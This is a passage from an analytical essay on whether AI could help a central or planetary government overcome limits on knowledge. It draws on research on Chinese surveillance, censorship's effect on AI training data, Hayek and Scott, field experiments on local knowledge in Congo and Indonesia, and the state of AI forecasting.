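Identifying opponents can also change how a ruler treats everyone else. Xu Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a dictator who cannot tell radicals from mildly dissatisfied moderates has to spend money on both. Public services will not win over the radicals, but they discourage moderates from joining a protest, which needs both groups to succeed. Once surveillance reveals who the radicals are, the dictator can arrest them and spend less on keeping the moderates happy.

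Xu Xu tested this using the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme. Its first phase built population databases and systems for tracking identity documents. About 40 prefectures had finished it by 2005, and the other 280 finished later. Security spending in the early prefectures rose by between 3.6% and 11.6% relative to the others, depending on the statistical method. Welfare spending grew more slowly there, and the shortfall was close to the extra security spending.

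The second phase installed street cameras in about 660 pilot counties, which completed their systems between 2008 and 2012. Relative to other counties, the number of political prisoners in these counties nearly doubled, while the number of hospital beds fell 2.4%. The prisoner figures come from a database kept by a US congressional commission, which recorded an average of 0.13 prisoners per county per year. That is only about 370 a year for the whole country, so the database almost certainly misses many cases.

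By 2017 the difference in arrests had disappeared. Xu Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most of the active dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide from surveillance, but the data cannot show which. A ruler looking only at arrest figures could not tell whether his opponents were in prison or still free and unknown to him.

Even when this kind of surveillance works, it mainly shows the ruler who is dangerous. It does not show him what most people want, and if Xu Xu's theory is right, he has less reason to find out, because he no longer needs to buy their support.

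### How much surveillance still depends on people

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that Chinese surveillance still relies largely on people, including police officers, Communist Party members and a network of part-time informants. He estimates from scattered local records that the informants make up very roughly 1% of the population. In his account, technology has strengthened an organisation that the party built decades earlier. He also argues that the party divides the work among several agencies so that no secret police force becomes powerful enough to threaten it. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen similarly describe a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations.

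At the same rate, a planetary government would need 80 million informants. They would add a principal-agent problem, since an informant can report someone to settle a grudge or invent information to seem useful.

AI could take over much of this work. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026), the political scientist Rory Truex interviewed Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, who study Chinese censorship. Roberts said that the difficulty of recruiting, training and monitoring staff limited surveillance before AI. When she and Pan began their research, large numbers of people read social media posts to decide which were objectionable. There is some evidence that machines are replacing police too. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrol.

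Accounts differ on how far automation has gone. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) describes current surveillance and censorship systems as having "no human in the loop". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes censorship in which AI flags material and people make the final judgements, especially in ambiguous cases. It also cites leaked documents describing how human analysts review alerts from systems that China exports and decide how to respond. I find Carnegie's account more convincing because it relies on evidence about particular systems. However, an analyst with thousands of alerts to review may approve most of them without much thought, as Ming emperors did with their secretaries' drafts.

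Somebody also has to act on the information. Iran installed AI cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that the cameras did not prevent the mass protests of January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. The Journal of Democracy summarizes Lian's later article, *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), with the phrase "seeing is not enforcing", because the people who enforce a ruler's orders can shirk or disobey. Better surveillance does not remove the ruler's dependence on these people, though machines that could make arrests might.

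### Searching for rare opponents

Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI will always struggle to find unknown opponents because there are so few of them. Suppose a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags will be a threat. If it scanned the whole world, it would flag about 80 million innocent people.

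Their conclusion that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic seems too strong. If the false alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.001%, the system would flag only about ten innocent people in a million. A second check that was also 99% accurate and made independent mistakes would cut the original 10,000 false alarms to about 100. But better software cannot guarantee that the data contain anything to distinguish a dissident from a harmless person with similar habits.

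A ruler may also accept many mistakes. Pan told Truex that Chinese officials tolerate many false positives to avoid missing a real threat. Pan thinks a backlash is likely only when the harm reaches a large share of the population, as it did during the lockdowns that led to China's White Paper protests in November 2022. Roberts added that more accurate surveillance might cause less anger and so strengthen the system. Better AI would therefore probably improve control, even if it never became accurate enough to satisfy a court.

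### Why frightened people make poor data

People sometimes misrepresent their real views because of social or political pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Even if a ruler accurately records everything such people say, the record will contain the views they pretend to hold rather than their real ones.

*Now Out of Never*, Kuran's 1991 article about the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, shows why this can be dangerous for a ruler. It uses the example of a society of ten people who differ in how much of the population must already be protesting before they join. One person will protest whatever the others do. Two need to see 20% of the population protesting, the next six need 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and the last needs 100%. At first only one person protests, which is 10% of the population and too few to bring in anyone else.

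Suppose that one of the two people who needed 20% becomes slightly braver and needs only 10%. She joins, and the two protesters bring in a third, who brings in a fourth, until nine of the ten are protesting. Just before she joined, this society looked exactly like the stable one, with one protester and nine apparently loyal citizens. A ruler with a perfect record of what everybody had done up to then would still have had no warning.

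Authoritarian governments have long tried to find out what people think without letting the public learn it too. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, cites petition systems and opinion polls that only officials may read as examples. In Kuran's example, publishing an honest poll could start a revolt, because each person would learn how many others were unhappy.

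### Training AI on censored speech

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (originally titled *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*), the political scientist Eddie Yang tested whether this problem also affects AI. Yang argues that people who fear repression avoid saying anything sensitive, so AI trained on what they say has few examples of the speech it is supposed to detect.

According to Farrell, Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and a model that a Chinese company used to score posts for political sensitivity. AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased. Accuracy fell most during political crises, when people began to say things they had previously kept to themselves. Adding more data from Weibo barely helped, because it had the same gaps. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors did not control, improved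 accuracy significantly.

Yang measured how well AI could censor, not how well it could show a ruler what people want, so the result directly shows only that past control can weaken later control. The same gaps in the data would presumably also make it harder to learn what people want, since a system trained on few complaints about the leadership will have difficulty estimating how common such complaints are.

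Censorship can affect AI even when its developers have no political aim. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared language software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with software trained on the Chinese version of Wikipedia. The two learned very different associations between adjectives and concepts such as democracy and freedom.

Today's language models are usually trained on a great deal of uncensored text, and Yang's Twitter result suggests that this should help them. But this text is an imperfect substitute for free speech within China, because Chinese speakers abroad talk about different things than people in China would if they could speak freely. More importantly, a planetary government would have this remedy only if some places remained uncensored. If it censored the whole world, its AI could still learn from old books and archives,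 but these would not show what people thought about this year's taxes.

### When AI repeats the ruler's beliefs

AI could also make a ruler more confident in mistaken beliefs. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that machine learning appeals to autocrats because it seems to reveal what their subjects think without the risks of open debate. But if the data reflect the regime's own assumptions, AI will present those assumptions as objective findings.

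Suppose two districts each have 100 acts of dissent a year, and the ruler believes the first is much less loyal. He sends 80% of his police there, and they record 80 acts of dissent in the first district and 20 in the second. A model trained on these records will rate the first district as four times as disloyal, and may recommend sending even more police.

Democracies have such feedback loops too, but Harari noted that a dictatorship lacks the independent critics who might expose them. Its officials may also make the error worse. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that officials tend to suppress alerts when the centre wants stability and exaggerate threats when it wants vigilance, much as Chinese cities under-reported pollution when they had targets to meet.

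Farrell describes the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" rather than established findings. The ruler could also, in principle, avoid the loop by sending some of his police to districts chosen at random. The records from those visits would show that the two districts were equally loyal, just as Brazil's random audits provided a fair sample of corruption. But he would have to suspect that he might be wrong, and his officials would have to be willing to tell him so.

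### Behaviour, complaints and petitions

One reply is that behaviour is harder to fake than speech. Someone who praises the government's food policy still has to buy food, and her purchases may reveal shortages that she would never mention. Many people also don't know they are being watched, so they have no reason to put on an act. Guo and Kostka write in *Knowing Is Disturbing* that authoritarian governments largely conceal digital surveillance and censorship from the public.

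People who know about surveillance may stop worrying about it. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that surveillance in China encourages people to follow everyday rules, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched and reconsider the risk. If so, surveillance probably records more candid behavior as its control over people weakens.

Anyone with something to hide can still use coded language, wear a mask or leave a phone at home. Passive data are therefore likely to be most reliable about things nobody bothers to hide, such as which towns are running short of medicine, and least reliable about plans for a protest. The data also leave motives unclear. A family that stops going to a clinic might be healthy, unable to afford it or afraid of giving its name.

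A ruler can also choose what to censor. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that China has solved the censor's dilemma by letting the internet keep the central government informed while preventing people from using it to organise. This fits what King, Pan and Roberts found in 2013, that Chinese censors tolerated much criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead to collective action. Selective censorship probably does let Beijing learn about bad roads and corrupt mayors. But it cannot show how people would behave if they saw others protesting, which is the information that mattered in Kuran's example.

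Language models could help most with complaints that people send in deliberately. The Qing court was overwhelmed by petitions, but a government could use a model to process every one and find that forty villages were complaining about the same dam. Petitioners want something done, so they have a reason to be specific. Pan is unsure whether such tools will save governments any work overall, since they also let people produce far more text.

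The model may also leave out the most important complaints. Summaries that Weibo generates from users' posts tend to favour positive views. Pan once asked the Chinese model DeepSeek about visiting part of the Great Wall, and the conversation disappeared when it reached Mao Zedong. Roberts found that DeepSeek refused to answer some questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. A government could fix this by keeping a less restricted model for its own use.

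Convincing people that complaining is safe would be harder. If a villager reports a violent police chief and the same system adds her name to a list of potential troublemakers, her neighbours will probably go on reporting potholes but stop reporting the police. The government could promise to keep petitions separate from security files, but people might not believe it. In Henan, officials used health codes introduced to control a disease to stop bank depositors from protesting.

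## Whether local knowledge can be moved to the centre

Fear is only one reason a government may not learn what villagers know. Some of their knowledge goes out of date before anyone could report it, and they could not explain some of it if an official asked. Local knowledge is what people on the spot know about particular places, people and moments. It is the subject of the most influential argument that no central authority can ever know enough.

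### Hayek's argument

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against proposals to run a whole economy from one office. He accepted that a panel of experts might assemble the best scientific knowledge, but he was more concerned with facts such as which machine is idle or where spare stock is held if supplies fail. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise travel half empty. A ministry could do the same job only if it heard about each ship before the ship sailed.

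AI affects the parts of the argument differently. Each person has a little of the relevant knowledge, and the pieces may contradict one another. The knowledge is also short-lived. Hayek thought economic problems arise only because things change, so somebody has to keep adjusting the plan, often daily.

Hayek also thought that this knowledge could not reach the centre as statistics. To compile statistics, an office has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters. A ministry may know that a province has 10,000 tonnes of coal, for example, but a factory manager needs to know whether any of it is the right grade and near a working railway.

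Some local knowledge is tacit, meaning that its holder can use it but cannot fully put it into words. Hayek says little about this directly in the 1945 essay, but his *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the English version of a 1968 lecture, argues that people could not describe many of their useful skills in detail to a government agency.

The lecture's main claim is that competition uncovers facts that would otherwise remain unknown. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman. Sony's surveys consistently suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched one in 1979 anyway. No office could have collected information about this demand beforehand, because people had not yet formed the preference. Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* makes the same point with a can of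 sparkling water. Most people cannot say in advance what they would pay for one and find out only when they are thirsty and see the price. The piece adds that Hayek had not fully developed this idea by 1945.

Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who could learn what he needed to know about everywhere else from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less tin, without needing to know about the mine.

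This argument is weaker against planetary government than against planetary economic planning, because a planetary government could leave tin and shipping to markets. It would still have to decide where to build flood defences, how much tax a household can afford and who is poor enough to need help. Markets give little guidance on these questions, so the government would face Hayek's problem of dispersed local knowledge and couldn't rely on markets to solve it.

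### Scott and the German forests

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott examined legibility, the degree to which people, land and activity are recorded in a form that distant officials can read and use. Such records always simplify, and Scott argued that the serious damage comes when a state changes the world to match them.

His opening case is forestry in Prussia and Saxony from the late eighteenth century. Officials wanted to know how much wood, and so how much revenue, a forest would produce. Foresters sorted the trees into size classes, worked out how much timber a standard tree in each class contained, and multiplied that by the number of trees in the class. They then began to replace the old mixed forests with rows of a single species, usually Norway spruce or Scotch pine, planted at the same time. These forests were easy to count and fell, and suited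 the foresters' tables. Peasants lost grazing, fodder and medicinal plants, which the tables left out.

The first generation of trees mostly grew very well on soil that the old forest had built up, but the second did much worse. Scott cites an estimate that production fell by 20% to 30%. Uniform forests were more vulnerable to storms and pests, and clearing away the undergrowth and dead wood had disrupted the supply of nutrients. Foresters later put up nesting boxes to bring back the birds.

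AI would have solved part of this problem. A government that could record every tree would not need to rely on a standard tree, and it could manage a mixed forest almost as easily as a uniform one. But the foresters would not have learned from better records that dead wood mattered, and the damage took about a century to become clear.

Scott chose schemes that failed, so his cases cannot show how often simplification leads to disaster. He thought the worst disasters required overconfidence in scientific design, a state willing to impose it by force and a society too weak to resist. Legibility can be useful without these conditions. VoxDev's *Tax capacity* summarises research from Liberia in which systematic information about citizens, combined with legal enforcement, produced lasting increases in tax collection.

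### A model of when central control wins

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig modelled Hayek's argument to work out what would change if AI made local knowledge easy to transfer. Their model is about firms, and in one example a headquarters and several local managers run a chain of cafés. Each manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify this effort in advance. Her reward therefore depends on bargaining afterwards, and her bargaining position depends on what she could earn alone. If she owns the café, she can carry on without headquarters, so she has more reason to make the effort than if she does not own it.

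The model uses four quantities:

- λ, which is at least 1, is the gain from coordination. It is the number of times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters runs her café together with others.
- α, between 0 and 1, is what a manager can achieve alone, as a share of what the same extra effort would be worth in partnership with headquarters.
- *N* is the number of local units.
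- *K* is the number of units that headquarters can process, meaning that it can take in their information and act on it in time. It resembles a span of control for information.

Suppose first that local knowledge cannot be transferred. If headquarters owns a café but falls out with its manager, the café is useless to headquarters, because nobody else knows how to run it. Owning it therefore gives headquarters no extra reason to invest. The manager invests less, because she can no longer run the café alone. Local ownership is better in this case, no matter how large the potential gain from coordination, because headquarters cannot achieve that gain without the managers' knowledge.

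If AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge needed to run it. Central ownership then has a benefit, λ, to set against the managers' weaker position. In the model's bargaining, the manager's partnership with headquarters has a weight of *w* = (*N* − 1)/(2(*N* + 1)), and what she could do alone has a weight of ½. Count the value of her extra effort in an ordinary partnership as 1. Under local ownership, the incentives of all the managers then add up to *N*(*w* + α/2). Under central ownership they add up to *K*λ*w*, because only the units that headquarters can process benefit from coordination. (Both totals leave out a term that is the same in each case.) Central ownership wins if the second total is larger, which rearranges to

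λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Qing China had 1,500 counties. If a magistrate working alone could achieve half of what he could in partnership with the court (α = 0.5), and the court could process only 50 counties, λ would have to exceed 45. Coordination would then have to make each magistrate's extra effort more than 45 times as valuable, which is hard to believe. If the court could process all 1,500 counties, λ would only have to exceed 1.5.

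When *K* equals *N*, the threshold also stops rising with size, and for any large number of units, whether 1,500 or 150,000, it is close to 1 + α. This is probably the clearest formal support for the idea that AI could remove the information limit on the size of a government. The result depends on *K* keeping pace with *N*. It also assumes that the gain from coordination is the same whichever units headquarters combines and however many there are, an assumption Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call "quite strong". Coordinating two districts on the same river is probably worth much more than coordinating one in Peru with one in Poland.

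Central ownership is better if λ is above the threshold and may still be better below it, because the condition leaves out some of the extra effort that headquarters makes when it owns everything. So a λ of 10 in the low-*K* example would not prove that the Qing should have left the counties alone.

The model's assumptions need to change before it can be applied to governments. A firm's headquarters and managers bargain over profits and either side can leave, whereas a peasant could not leave the Qing state. In the model, a manager's ability to work alone is also useful because it encourages her to invest. A ruler who fears that a province able to act alone will rebel may centralise even when this makes the province poorer.

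Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have some evidence that firms centralise when information becomes easier to obtain. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. American retailing has since become much more concentrated, and studies have found that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger. Most of this evidence predates modern AI, and large firms may invest more in technology because they are large. The cookie example may also not apply to government tasks such as flood relief, which are harder to standardise than baking.

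### Which objections AI might overcome

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb objects that head offices have tacit knowledge too. In a café franchise, the manual already covers many local decisions, while the skills in marketing and supply chains are at head office. AI could give café owners these skills, and they would then need head office less. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could move outwards, but they expect centralisation to remain more attractive where units depend heavily on one another.

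Goldfarb's argument amounts to a higher α in the formula. If *K* equals *N* and there are many units, raising α from 0.5 to its maximum of 1 raises the threshold only from about 1.5 to about 2. AI for local managers would therefore weaken the case for centralisation but not defeat it. The effect on a government could be larger than the formula suggests, since a district with AI as good as the ministry's lawyers and engineers might no longer think it needed the ministry. Goldfarb expects AI to spread widely, as the internet did, and has "quibbles" with drawing sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of firms.

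The Cosmos Institute essay, by contrast, denies that AI can absorb all the relevant knowledge. It describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and differences from earlier meetings, but she could not list these cues. A company could train AI on recordings of such meetings, but somebody would have to decide what to record. The essay argues that this decision already requires much of the judgement the AI is supposed to learn.

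The claim about tacit skill is the weaker part of this argument. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, said that schooling in the theory of the car could not replace a driver's skill. He was right about theory, but driverless cars learned from examples instead. The essay replies that reading people is a different kind of problem, and that AI "falters in complicated social reasoning games". A reader commented on Cosmos Institute's site that predictions of this form "have not had a great decade", which seems right. People's inability to explain a skill is no longer a good reason to think a machine cannot learn it.

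The point about recording is stronger, as the German forests show, although human ministries have the same problem. Better AI could reduce it by recording far more and noticing patterns that nobody had asked about. However, a person learns some things only because of who she is. The business owner may tell a bank manager he has known for ten years that his brother has stopped lending him money, but he might not tell a ministry's camera, however intelligent the software behind it.

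A government cannot collect knowledge that people have yet to create by acting, but it can experiment. A planetary government could let fifty districts design their own flood relief and copy whatever worked best, and AI would make the results much easier to compare. But this means leaving real decisions to the districts, including decisions the centre thinks are mistaken. Morita could overrule his company's research because he was its co-founder, but a district official with the same hunch would need permission. If the centre refused, there would be no other country to try the idea.

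Acemoglu (2023) thinks the idea that AI could make central planning work answers Hayek only superficially. Even if AI could do everything that markets do with information, he would still object to the concentration of power. About five million Ukrainians died in the famine of the early 1930s. In Acemoglu's account, Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as he could, so the famine was not caused by a failure to calculate the right allocation. Better AI would not answer this objection, and it could make a ruler like Stalin more effective. Acemoglu also worries that AI may centralise information even in a market economy, if a large share of humanity gets its information from the same model.

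The AI company Thinking Machines also sides with Hayek. DBx (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which the company argues that central planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting", and that a centralised intelligence would face the same problem. An AI company is unlikely to underrate AI, but Thinking Machines sells tools for customising models and would benefit if others accepted its argument.

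AI seems likely to overcome the objections that knowledge is scattered, short-lived or hard to put into words, at least where machines can observe the relevant behaviour. It helps much less with knowledge that people will not share or have not yet created, and does nothing about a ruler's motives. But a planetary government would need only enough knowledge to govern, which is a less demanding standard than total planning. Another of the essay's readers, who thought Scott more relevant than Hayek, accepted that complete central planning might be impossible but saw "a lot of room for 10xing current central planning". Researchers can test how much of the relevant knowledge can be moved to the centre.

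### Chiefs and tax collectors in Kananga

Kananga is a city of more than a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Its provincial government used to raise about 30 US cents per person per year in tax. In 2018 the government ran a property tax campaign and randomly assigned 356 neighbourhoods to different kinds of collector. Balán, Bergeron and colleagues compared the results in *Local Elites as State Capacity* (2021).

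Tax ministry agents collected the tax door to door in some neighbourhoods, and city chiefs did so in others. The chiefs are respected residents who settle disputes and organise repairs to roads and bridges. Agents and chiefs received the same pay for what they collected, charged the same rates (about $2 a year for most houses and $9 for the better-built ones) and issued printed receipts. In a third group of neighbourhoods, ministry agents collected the tax after spending half a day with the chief, who went through the register line by line and rated each owner's ability and willingness to pay on a three-point scale.

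The state agents got 6.3% of owners to pay, while the chiefs got 9.5% to pay and raised 44% more revenue. When chiefs briefed the state agents, the share of owners who paid was 2.2 percentage points higher than without a briefing, which is roughly two-thirds of the gain from using chiefs as collectors.

The experiment also gives good evidence that the chiefs did better because of what they knew. They made no more visits than the state agents, and they were no better at collecting money while registering properties, when every collector had to go from house to house in order. Their advantage appeared only once they could choose whom to visit again. State agents tended to return to the better-looking houses, whereas chiefs went to people who had cash and thought well of the government, whatever their houses looked like. The briefings also helped more when the chief had done well in a quiz about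 his neighbours.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to move local knowledge to the centre. Two ratings per household are a very crude summary, yet they captured much of what mattered. The rest may have been lost in the summary or become outdated during the month, since a chief might learn at any time that a neighbour had just been paid. An AI system that talked to the chief every day might recover some of it. It would still depend on his honesty, and he might become less frank if he expected his answers to cost his friends money every year.

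The chiefs were also about two percentage points more likely than state agents to take bribes, which were usually smaller payments made in place of the tax. Balán and colleagues calculate that the government would prefer its own agents only if it considered a dollar of bribes 15 times as important as a dollar of net revenue. They also argue that chiefs are a short-term solution. A state with computerised records from banks and employers should eventually collect far more than either group did in Kananga, where at least nine owners in ten still paid nothing.

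### Who counts as poor in Indonesia

Everybody in Kananga agreed on what the chiefs' knowledge was for. The Indonesian government faced a harder question when it wanted to give money to the poor. In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) worked with the government in one neighbourhood in each of 640 villages to compare ways of choosing who should receive a single payment of about $3.

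In a third of the villages, officials used a proxy means test, here a formula with 49 indicators, including the type of roof and whether the family had a motorbike. In another third, villagers met and ranked every household. A facilitator hung up a string with "poorest" at one end and "most well-off" at the other, and the villagers decided where to put a card for each family. The remaining villages used a hybrid, in which villagers ranked the households and officials then applied the formula to those near the bottom.

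The formula misclassified 30% of households, judged by whether they consumed less than about $2 per person per day, adjusted for local prices. The villagers' error rate was about three percentage points higher. Most of their extra mistakes concerned households close to the poverty line, and they were at least as good as the formula at finding the very poorest. Simulations suggested that the choice of method would not significantly change the national poverty rate. The meetings cost $65 per village, not counting the villagers' time, compared with $146 for the formula.

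There was no sign that village leaders favoured their relatives. Leaders and their families were less likely to get on the list when the village chose, though the $3 at stake may have been too little to justify the embarrassment of favouritism. The villagers beat the formula at the start of the meetings, but they tired and became less accurate as they worked through the cards, which took more than an hour and a half on average. AI could help limit this loss of accuracy.

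The difference seems to arise mainly because the villagers defined poverty differently, not simply because they knew less. Their rankings contained information about consumption that the formula missed, but they paid more attention to a family's ability to earn. For example, they considered widows poorer than other people who consumed the same amount. Even a perfect prediction of consumption would therefore not have matched the villagers' list, and more data could not show which definition was right.

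People much preferred the villagers' choices. They drew 60% fewer complaints than the formula's, and neighbourhood heads were 38 percentage points more likely to consider the method appropriate. Public acceptance matters because more than 2,000 village officials had refused to take part in an earlier national programme after protests about who was on its lists.

The hybrid's results are discouraging for attempts to combine local knowledge with central checking. Villagers spent an evening ranking their neighbours, and officials then changed the result. People left fewer complaints in the suggestion boxes about the hybrid than about the formula, but in the household survey they were no more satisfied with it than with the formula alone. A planetary government that collected local opinions and let AI make the final decision might get a similar response, even if its decisions were more accurate.

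In a later experiment, reported in *Targeting the poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues compared the formula with self-targeting, which requires less knowledge at the centre. People who think they qualify apply, and officials then check them. Across 600 Indonesian villages, self-targeting found poorer recipients than the formula did and cost less to administer. Applying takes time, so families who doubted that they would qualify probably did not apply, and the government did not have to survey them to learn that they were not poor.

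## Limits on forecasting and steering societies

A government can know which families are poor today without knowing which will be poor in five years or how a new benefit would affect them. Better AI can reduce the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data or skill. Some uncertainty would remain for even the most capable forecaster, because some events depend on chance and people react to forecasts. But a government can also steer without forecasting far ahead, by acting, watching the results and adjusting its policies.

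### Predicting individual lives

The Fragile Families study followed children born in large American cities around 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 prediction challenge that used the study's data. Researchers received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, mostly covering the years from birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction, for families whose results they had not seen.

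The 160 teams did poorly. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect, the best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the truth, so a better choice of method would probably not have helped much.

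Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. Their paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), divides a model's error into learning error and irreducible error. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for people who look identical in the data. Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among those people.

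The case of a boy referred to as Charles shows how irreducible error arises. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but he reported 1.75. He attended school online, and that term he had moved to the basement, where he often played video games instead. His mother put a stop to it, and his grades recovered. No model could have predicted the low grades from data that ended at age nine.

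Calling an error "irreducible" means only that nobody can reduce it with the data available. A girl called Lola did much better than predicted, partly because an elderly neighbour looked after her before school, which the survey had not recorded. A government that watched people more closely might have recorded it. But extra variables also make learning harder. With 1,000 variables, a model that considers each one and every pair has 500,500 numbers to estimate. AI could help estimate them, but it could not have recorded events that had not happened yet, such as Charles's move to the basement six years later.

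Newer models have improved on some of these results. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) introduced life2vec, which processes the events in Danish government records somewhat as a language model processes words. It beat earlier methods at predicting deaths and aspects of personality. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, trained a language model on the histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. Given part of a person's history, it correctly predicted the type of the next event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method. It predicted both the event and the person's age correctly 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%. The language model was therefore much better at predicting the timing of events, but only slightly better at predicting their type.

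A larger test in the Netherlands found no such advantage. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to predict who would have a child within three years. Some used government records on the whole population, with about 4 million people to learn from, while others used a survey of fewer than 1,400. The best model based on the records found 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of those it picked out had one. The best survey model found 66%, and 91% of those it picked out had a child. A fine-tuned language model and a version of life2vec both did slightly worse on the records than ordinary decision trees.

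The survey model scored higher partly because births were more common in its sample, but it also did better when both models made predictions for the same people. Its main advantage came from people's answers about whether and when they wanted children. A model using only these answers beat most of the models the teams submitted. This suggests that asking people can be more useful to a government than collecting more records about them, provided they are not afraid to answer honestly.

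Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of chance in conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the two percentages above and equals 1 for perfect prediction. Chance alone would limit any model to a maximum score between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the data and on how many births result from contraceptive failure. The actual scores were 0.76 for the survey and 0.59 for the records, so predictions could still improve considerably.

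Much of government does not require predictions about individuals. A ministry planning schools needs to know how many children there will be, but it does not need to know who will have them. If a million people each have an independent 15% chance of having a child, the expected total is 150,000, with a standard deviation of about 360. As with the mistakes of AI officials, independent errors mostly average out, but shared errors, such as those a recession causes, do not.

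### Forecasting political and economic events

AI now forecasts this kind of event about as well as the best human forecasters. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from statistical series and others from prediction markets and similar platforms. In April 2026 superforecasters still led the best AI on the market and platform questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July an AI system ranked above them on these questions too, and several systems were statistically level with them overall.

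Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human predictions date from 2024. The objection is reasonable, but a separate contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem and gives a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had won by 20 points. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that a bot led another Metaculus tournament on 20 August 2026 and that bots held five of the top ten places.

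An AI that matches the best human forecasters may still be unable to predict events far ahead. ForecastBench began in 2024, so it cannot yet have scored a forecast made more than a few years in advance. Forecasters also receive the current market price for some questions, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that by August no entrant, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. AI may therefore be relying partly on the knowledge of the people who trade on these markets.

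Overall accuracy can also hide failures on the questions that matter most. ForecastBench includes questions based on ACLED, a database of political violence. Many conflict forecasts are easy because wars tend to continue. Suppose 20 of 150 countries are at war, and during the next year two of the wars end and two new ones begin. A forecaster who predicted no change would be right about 146 countries, or 97%, but would miss both new wars.

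Language models can also stand in for people in surveys. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. The model matched their answers 85% as well as they did when they retook the survey two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of her answers, the model would get about 68% right. Such simulations could be a cheap way to find out which parts of a proposal people dislike. But the study tested what people say about familiar questions, and a new policy may change what they do.

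### Predicting what a policy will do

A government usually wants to know what will happen if it acts, which is harder than predicting what will happen anyway. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that forecasting researchers still think AI is worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another occurs.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not help a government decide what to do. Famine is more likely in provinces that receive emergency grain than elsewhere, because governments send grain where harvests have failed. A forecast based on this pattern would be accurate, but a minister who read it as advice would stop sending the grain. The minister needs a causal forecast, which compares the risk of famine in the same province with and without the grain.

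AI could get closer to a causal answer by considering thousands of combinations of harvests, prices and stocks. But the answer is hard to check because nobody sees what would have happened without the grain. To get round this, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using the strategy game Freeciv. Unlike a government running a real province, they can reload a saved game, change one decision and play again.

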